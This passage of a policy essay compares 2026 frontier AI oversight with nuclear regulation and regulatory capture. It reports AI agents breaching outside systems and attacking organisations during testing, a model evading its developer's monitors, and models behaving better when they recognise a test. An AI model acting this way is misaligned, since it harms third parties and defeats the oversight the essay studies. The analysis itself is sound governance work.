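The law lists topics that a framework must cover but doesn't set the level of risk at which a developer must stop. A company could therefore comply by promising little and keeping its promise, while a more ambitious company could be fined for missing one of its own targets. Publication offers some protection because critics can compare companies' promises.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

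### The European powers

The EU is the only one of these governments that can fine a developer for refusing to hand over a model for testing. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026.

The EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. The office can object to what it reads, but a developer does not have to wait for its approval.

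If the Commission suspects a problem, it can request documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. These powers resemble the NRC's power to shut down a running reactor more than its power to license a new one.

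A company that breaks the rules or refuses the Commission's demands could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the fine could be up to €600 million.

### The first investigations and the research exemption

The Commission may soon use these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of enforcement.

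The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected anyone in the EU. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission is only assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that both sets of breaches happened during testing and that lawyers doubt the Act covers them. The exemption is meant to let universities and start-ups experiment without first satisfying rules written for products.

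Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's wording gives this view some support. Its duty to reduce systemic risks covers those arising from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the developers can reply that they never meant to test in the real world and that their models got there by accident.

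Either reading could be right. The exemption would be harder to claim if the same model was already on sale in the EU. Otherwise, a broad exemption would prevent the AI Office from acting on a dangerous model until the developer chose to sell it, even after the model had broken into another company's systems. A narrow exemption would extend the Commission's oversight into developers' laboratories, which the legislators may not have intended. If the Commission imposes a fine, a court will probably have to settle the question.

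### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISI tests unreleased models only when developers agree to share them. The White House completed a voluntary framework for such testing in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't check how demanding the framework is or whether a developer has followed it.

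The administration has more influence over releases than CAISI's lack of legal power would suggest. It asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may be legally accurate, but deciding who can use a new model is a large part of deciding whether to release it.

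### The British institute and borrowed access

AISI also depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026), so access was already less dependable than it looked.

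The White House then changed its mind, and American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That is a short time for a nuclear regulator, but AISI can test a new model in less than a week.

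British politicians disagree about whether to make access compulsory. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee also found that no British body has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

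The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had made a similar case in July. It wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set release conditions and intervene when a model causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law.

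One argument for the voluntary system is that, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has given AISI enough access to find dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. Another is that most leading developers are in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might choose to delay its release there. Under the voluntary system, however, AISI cannot make a developer submit a model for testing.

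AISI does not need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But nobody can recall an open-weight model if the tests reveal a problem.

### What AISI tells the public

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a great deal, including results that developers may not welcome. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model stayed within its authorised limits better than its predecessor did. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the earlier model. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out one kind of unauthorised attack more often than earlier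 OpenAI models had.

Both findings can be true, because the tests covered different situations. A model may behave better in everyday work and worse when an attack would help it finish a task. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would not have known about the second result. (OpenAI also volunteered some unflattering evidence of its own: when testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.)

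But the public cannot tell which models AISI has tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may have found nothing alarming, kept the results private or never received the model.

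Testing has also caused problems. In 122 runs of a hacking test on 25–28 July, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of these actions reached real systems. AISI found no resulting harm and disclosed the incident. It has since tightened the security of its tests, though it said in October that work remained.

### Private evaluators

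Developers also invite private evaluators to test their models. Irregular, a security company, ran three sets of hacking tests on GPT-6 Astra. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the set that uses real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
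| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels may be unreliable, since the older model did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". The improvement at all three levels is more informative. On a separate set of longer scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

Private evaluators are funded in different ways. Irregular is a commercial firm. METR, a nonprofit, has relied on donations and has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. Payment is only one source of pressure. Private evaluators cannot compel access, so even one that charges nothing needs the developer to grant it access again, and the access agreement may also limit what it can publish.

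### One review in detail

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 is the clearest example of what a voluntary reviewer can do. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building. In earlier test networks, it had deliberately left a weak point for models to find. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that AISI left none in Zero Energy and that experts reviewed the network's security design.

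OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Switching off the safeguards makes sense for testing, because if the model refused a task, testers would learn little about what it could do if someone got around the refusal.

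| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive, since AISI accepted that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

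It is less clear how well the result carries over to real networks. No security team monitored the simulated network or responded to the attack, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have escaped detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords or other credentials. The next version will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start inside it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

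The set-up error and the missing defenders made the test easier, so Zero Energy does not show that the models could break into a well-defended company. The models may still be capable of more than AISI saw. AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because passing one test does not show the most a model can do.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and the models had done this in the simulation. Irregular used different challenges and also found a sharp rise in ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This agreement is stronger evidence than a second reading of OpenAI's documents would have been.

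But OpenAI had already chosen its highest risk rating, so AISI was confirming the company's own unfavorable assessment. A harder test would come if a developer rated a model fairly safe and AISI disagreed. AISI could tell the developer and ministers, and perhaps the public, but it could not change the rating or delay the release.

The report also did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for a model this capable. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI for that information. OpenAI reported that when it tested attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra into helping with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, though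 OpenAI's other safeguards, such as monitoring, might catch some of these. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with even tighter protections and extra vetting for customers who want fewer refusals.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and published its safety documents on 17 November, four days after AISI's testing ended. AISI published its report two weeks later. The institute had no power to make OpenAI wait for the report, or to make any other developer submit a model to the same test. It plans to run Zero Energy on models from other laboratories, but can compare them only if those laboratories agree to take part.

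## Whether frontier AI reviewers would fail in the same ways

The United States, Britain and the EU do not require AI developers to get a licence before releasing a model, so nobody can observe how an AI licensing body would behave there. One can still check which of the eight features from the nuclear cases AI reviewers already have, but the last column of the table is prediction.

| Feature | Evidence in 2026 | Prediction under a licensing law |
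| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty or pressure to promote the industry | Present | Likely to continue |
| Information dependence | Present, though reviewers can test models themselves | Likely to continue, with better access |
| Review after the money is spent | Present | Avoidable if review starts before training |
| Safety issues deferred without a deadline | Present | Likely unless the law sets dates |
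| Old models exempt from new rules | Mixed | Avoidable, except for models anyone can download |
| Voluntary measures in place of requirements | Present, less so in the EU | Likely to shrink |
| No strong second reviewer | Mixed | Could get worse |
| Credibility that rests on past approvals | Absent | Likely to appear |

### Promotion and voluntary promises

CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The White House also wants the industry to move fast. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism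 and police yourselves."

Audits may still find problems that a company has missed. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and Japan's electricity companies also prepared for severe accidents on a largely voluntary basis.

European governments have their own companies to protect. Two experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral.

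A licensing law would turn some voluntary promises into duties, and could move the American reviewer out of the Commerce Department. It probably would not remove the pressure to promote the industry, because a government that believes it is racing China has a reason to hurry its regulator, wherever in government it sits, as the White House has shown with the NRC. Legislators might also copy the companies' existing promises into the law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this, because they would have little new to do while their competitors had to catch up.

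### Who sees the evidence

Outside reviewers depend on developers for access to models and for most of what they know about how those companies use the models internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this dependence works when a developer is fairly cooperative. Anthropic let the nonprofit see confidential material about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but kept the right to redact anything not public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

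Anthropic redacted the material out of concern that it could help other developers move faster, which is reasonable. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. METR's evaluators had more evidence than the Japanese reviewers of Hamaoka, who accepted Chubu's figures without having seen the contractor's reports. Readers are in a weaker position because they must trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly mean several things.

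A licensing law could guarantee reviewers access to models and documents. This would reduce their dependence on the developer but not end it, because the developer would still create most of the records.

Frontier AI currently has several second reviewers. AISI and Irregular each ran their own tests on GPT-6 Astra, which is better than having two bodies review the same file, but neither is guaranteed a place in the process. Some people interviewed by Wei and colleagues also doubted that private auditors were independent enough, partly because the auditors attend the same events as people from the industry.

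Creating a single licensing agency could weaken this arrangement, because a developer that has to satisfy the agency has less reason to invite other reviewers. Japan merged its two nuclear regulators after Fukushima, which left nobody to check the review of the Hamaoka plant.

### Sunk costs, open problems and old models

Developers usually submit models for outside testing after paying to train them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million and projected $1 billion by 2027. A reviewer who objects then is in a similar position to the NRC objecting to a finished reactor. The pressure to approve may be weaker, because a developer can retrain a rejected model, add safeguards or sell it only to vetted customers. But competitors may overtake a model within months, so even a short delay can be expensive.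 A licence to begin training would let the regulator object earlier, though neither it nor the developer would yet know exactly what the model could do.

In September 2026, days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring were still too weak for developers to go on building more powerful models "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. This deferred safety issue resembles one of the NRC's old generic issues because several developers share it, they know about it, and no public body has given them a date for solving it. A licensing body could easily repeat the NRC's practice of letting each applicant proceed while the common problem remains unsolved.

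Old models are easier to fix than old reactors if the developer runs them on its own computers, because it can change the safeguards for every customer at once or withdraw the model. It cannot do either with an open-weight model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave developers until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply. This exemption was generous, but it had an end date, unlike the exemptions for old American reactors.

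No AI reviewer yet has past approvals to defend. AISI could publish unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra without admitting a mistake of its own. A licensing body would start to lose this freedom once it issued its first licence. The problem might be milder than it was for NISA, since developers replace models quickly while reactors run for decades. However, a developer may use the same safeguards in several models, and a flaw in them would call the approval of all those models into question.

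### How companies influence AI policy

The best available study of capture in American AI policy found a lot of industry influence but did not conclude that it amounted to capture. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and grantmakers. Four of the interviews were with European or British experts. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

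They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Mechanism | Interviews that named it as important |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
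| Information management: withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| Deference to executives' and engineers' status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Delaying or disrupting procedures | 1 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

The former congressional staffer said that technical discussions can favour a company. The staffer compared arguing with a developer over its own measurements to arguing with the military over whether a strategy will work, because the military produces the statistics and knows them better. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies had treated demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of ethics, though it covered only a small part of the harm.

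Public records support the finding on advocacy. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. That year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI were with industry.

Most interviewees nevertheless did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The study shows which channels companies use to influence policy, but not that this influence led to a harmful decision. In 2024 there were few decisions to examine, because no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI.

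The counts also call for some caution. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and showing them a list may have reminded them of mechanisms they would not otherwise have mentioned. The counts reflect how many experts thought a mechanism important, not how much it changed policy. The study deliberately left out influence that might benefit the public.

One interviewee, an executive at an advocacy group, predicted that officials would move between regulators and companies more often once rules existed. The executive compared AI to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside it. The prediction may be right, but the nuclear inquiries found much less evidence about such job moves than about who chose the methods and supplied the facts.

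### OpenAI proposes a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a way to decide how far AI development should go before safety research catches up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. To score it, researchers take text it has not seen, look up the probability p it gave to each token that came next, and average −ln p across those tokens. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

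Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In one respect this is better than the NRC's treatment of generic issues, because development would wait for a solution to the safety problem instead of continuing without one.

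Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not name a first limit, choose anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules.

The proposal has merits. Perplexity is a number, so it leaves less room for argument than a promise to write a convincing safety case. A METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thought it was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers are learning to get more from the same amount of computing. OpenAI also published its scores, which gave its competitors useful information.

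### Objections from Kaplan and others

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with his company's scores and an offer to collaborate. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises them: developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

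Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for example on science problems or computer code. Perplexity measures the model before this stage, so it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. Lorica points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's models before this stage also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in that period.

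Reinforcement learning also has its own alignment problems, so a limit that encouraged more of it might make models harder to control. Developers who found better training methods while the limit was in place could make a large jump in capability once it was raised.

Developers could also game a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would give almost no probability to any token containing that letter, so its average loss on ordinary text would be terrible and it would appear to be far from the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good as one of several measures.

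Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,050. One company's system divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,500:

1,050 / 1,300 ≈ 0.81 and 1,050 / 1,500 = 0.70.

Only the second model seems to have reached Pachocki's range. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this particular problem. Pachocki had himself named comparison between developers as a difficulty, along with progress outside this stage of training.

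### What the safety label and the yardstick have in common

Before Three Mile Island, utilities proposed which equipment counted as "safety-related", and the NRC paid little attention to the rest, including the relief valve that stuck open during the accident. An AI regulator could leave a similar gap if it limited only perplexity, because companies would still be free to use reinforcement learning to make models much more capable.

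In both cases the company knows the technology best and suggests where the regulator should look. The suggestion may still be honest. The utilities' classification of the valves looked reasonable one item at a time, and perplexity is a reasonable thing to measure.

OpenAI, however, made its proposal in public, and a competitor and several outside critics had answered within two weeks. Nobody outside the NRC and the utilities had much occasion to argue about valve labels. Kaplan also has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the objection could still be correct.

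Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These cover some of what perplexity leaves out, but again a developer chose them and supplied the first figures.

No regulator has adopted either company's measures, so none of this is capture. But a regulator that adopted a measure without examining it closely could repeat what happened with Japan's tsunami method. An AI regulator could avoid this by having its own experts try to cheat each measure before adopting it.

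### What a model allows that an earthquake does not

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, much of it about weapons and treaties, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

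The most helpful difference is that an AI reviewer can rerun a test on the model itself, whereas nobody can repeat the Nankai earthquake to check Chubu's figures. Suppose a developer chose favourable examples and reported that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, when the true rate is 92%. A reviewer who writes 200 new requests should see about 16 failures, not the 2 implied by the reported rate. A few days of testing would expose selection like Chubu's, as long as the reviewer chose the requests and the developer supplied the same model that it sells.

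Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Pachocki expects this to continue. Unlike a cooling pump, a model might perform better because an inspector is watching, in which case repeating the test would only repeat the misleading result. Reviewers therefore also need records of what models do in ordinary use, and those come from the developer.

Other differences make AI harder to review:

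- AI has no settled design basis. The NRA and Chubu at least agreed that Hamaoka had to withstand an earthquake, and argued about its strength. AI reviewers do not yet agree on which dangers a model must withstand or what would prove that it can. *Certified Safe* counts writing such requirements, and finding reliable experiments for them, among the main obstacles to licensing.
- Few companies develop frontier models. The NRC could judge Davis-Besse by the cracks in six similar reactors. An AI reviewer has fewer cases to compare, and loses sight of a large part of the industry if one company refuses to cooperate.
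- Independent experts are scarce. Universities often lack the computing power to study large models and need companies' help to do so. A regulator looking for a second opinion may find that most of the qualified people have worked for a developer or want to.
- Developers move quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace it would release about seven models during one 18-month reactor review. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

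The small number of developers is also an advantage, because a few dozen inspectors could follow all of them closely. That would be impossible in an industry with thousands of firms.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

A common objection to licensing is that it would give big developers a barrier against new rivals, which Stigler thought every industry wants from the state. The large companies have asked for rules. *Certified Safe* lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters of approval regulation. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety commitments that are now voluntary.

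Fixed costs would also hurt small companies more. If a licence cost $50 million in tests and paperwork, it would add 5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to the cost of a $100 million one. A law that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would rule out open-weight models, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones.

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak or absent rules than about companies using AI policy to limit competition, which only three discussed. One of the three, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered because the billion-dollar cost of a training run already keeps most people out. Another thought developers were not seeking such barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success. This second argument is much weaker now that developers have large sales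 to protect.

The researchers also noted that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. This counts against the idea that they see licensing as a valuable shield, since a company that wanted such a shield would presumably lobby for it privately. The gap also makes an executive's public support for licensing weak evidence of what the company wants.

In the nuclear cases, established companies mostly tried to weaken or delay safety rules. Japan's electricity companies fought new requirements for their own reactors. In the United States, some of the strongest recent pressure to loosen the NRC's rules came from start-ups. New entrants can have as much reason as incumbents to want a weak regulator, and a policy that favors new entrants does not necessarily serve the public.

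The usual remedy is to require licences only above a certain amount of computing power, so that small developers avoid the cost. *Certified Safe* recommends this but concedes that the threshold may be a poor filter. The threshold will also become less reliable as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. A regulator could add a test of what the model can do, and charge fees in proportion to the developer's size. The objection is a good reason to design a licence carefully and to be suspicious of requirements that cost newcomers a lot without making models safer, but a weaker reason to leave the most capable models unlicensed.

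### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above the computing threshold, and would have to show that its security measures were in place. During training, the regulator and the developer would together write a list of requirements, with an experiment for each. The developer could release the model only if the results met the requirements.

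The nuclear record gives this approach some support. Because companies needed the NRA's approval to restart reactors, it could refuse Tsuruga 2 when the owner failed to prove that a fault was inactive. An AI reviewer without that power would have to prove danger before it could ask a company to wait. Starting the review before training would also reduce the pressure created by money already spent.

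But approval did not protect the NRA from false evidence at Hamaoka. A jointly written list of tests also gives the developer a chance to leave out the awkward ones, much as American reactor applicants did not have to analyse two independent failures. The proposal's evidence from aviation is weaker than it looks, because its count of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

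A further difficulty is that a developer could use an unapproved model inside the company, where the regulator might not notice.

### Watching and testing

Continuous supervision is meant to deal with internal use. Supervisors would have a standing right to see documents, question staff and attend meetings, instead of waiting for a release. Anthropic plans something similar. Evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and would report incidents.

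This could help a great deal, but the NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw signs of corrosion without understanding them. Supervisors need to know what to look for, and they need a reason to stay sceptical of people they see every day. Rotating supervisors between developers would help them stay sceptical. A weakness specific to Anthropic's plan is that a company that invites evaluators can presumably stop inviting them.

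Independent testing is the safeguard with the best nuclear evidence. According to Kotaro Tatsumi's account in the Diet, Chubu's staff feared an independent recalculation more than anything else. AISI already tests models itself, so a law would mainly need to guarantee access, let the reviewer keep its test questions secret, and provide funding that doesn't depend on the developers' goodwill. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for the wider field, including universities and auditors. If a government could adopt only one of these safeguards, independent testing would probably be the best choice.

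### Deadlines and publication

Deadlines can help either the regulator or the company, depending on what happens when one is missed. A 1938 US law gave drug regulators only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, so a slow review helped the manufacturer. Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962. A deadline helps the regulator if missing it stops the company, as it did for Kyushu Electric. An AI law could likewise let a developer release a model with a known problem, under a permit that expires on a fixed date unless the developer solves the problem. For a model that is replaced every few months, that date would have to be weeks away rather than years.

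Publication lets outsiders find mistakes that a regulator has missed or would prefer to ignore. NISA reviewed tsunami risk in private and kept no record, so outsiders had no chance to find its mistakes. AI reviewers have a better reason for secrecy, because a full report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals. METR's right to say where a company had redacted its evidence is a good compromise, and AISI could adopt a version of it by naming every model it has tested. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that disclosure rules alone would restrain companies. They are probably right, since someone with power still has to act on what the public learns.

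### Jobs and parliaments

Limits on employment look less urgent. Promised jobs were the least supported explanation for NISA's failures, and Japan's no-return rule concerned ministries rather than companies. A strict ban in AI could also keep out the people a regulator most needs. A waiting period before officials join a developer and a rule against reviewing a former employer would keep out fewer of them. Both would still need enforcement, and one academic told Wei and colleagues that government checks for conflicts of interest were less rigorous in AI than in older industries.

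Legislators can supervise a regulator without approving each model themselves. The permanent expert committee that NAIIC proposed would probably achieve more than annual reports, which seemed to do little for competition authorities. Questions from individual members can also be effective, as when Tatsumi's exposed the errors in the NRA's charts. The British committee that listed ten gaps in AI oversight could do similar work if it hired a few people who can read test results and asked AISI each year which models it had requested but not received.
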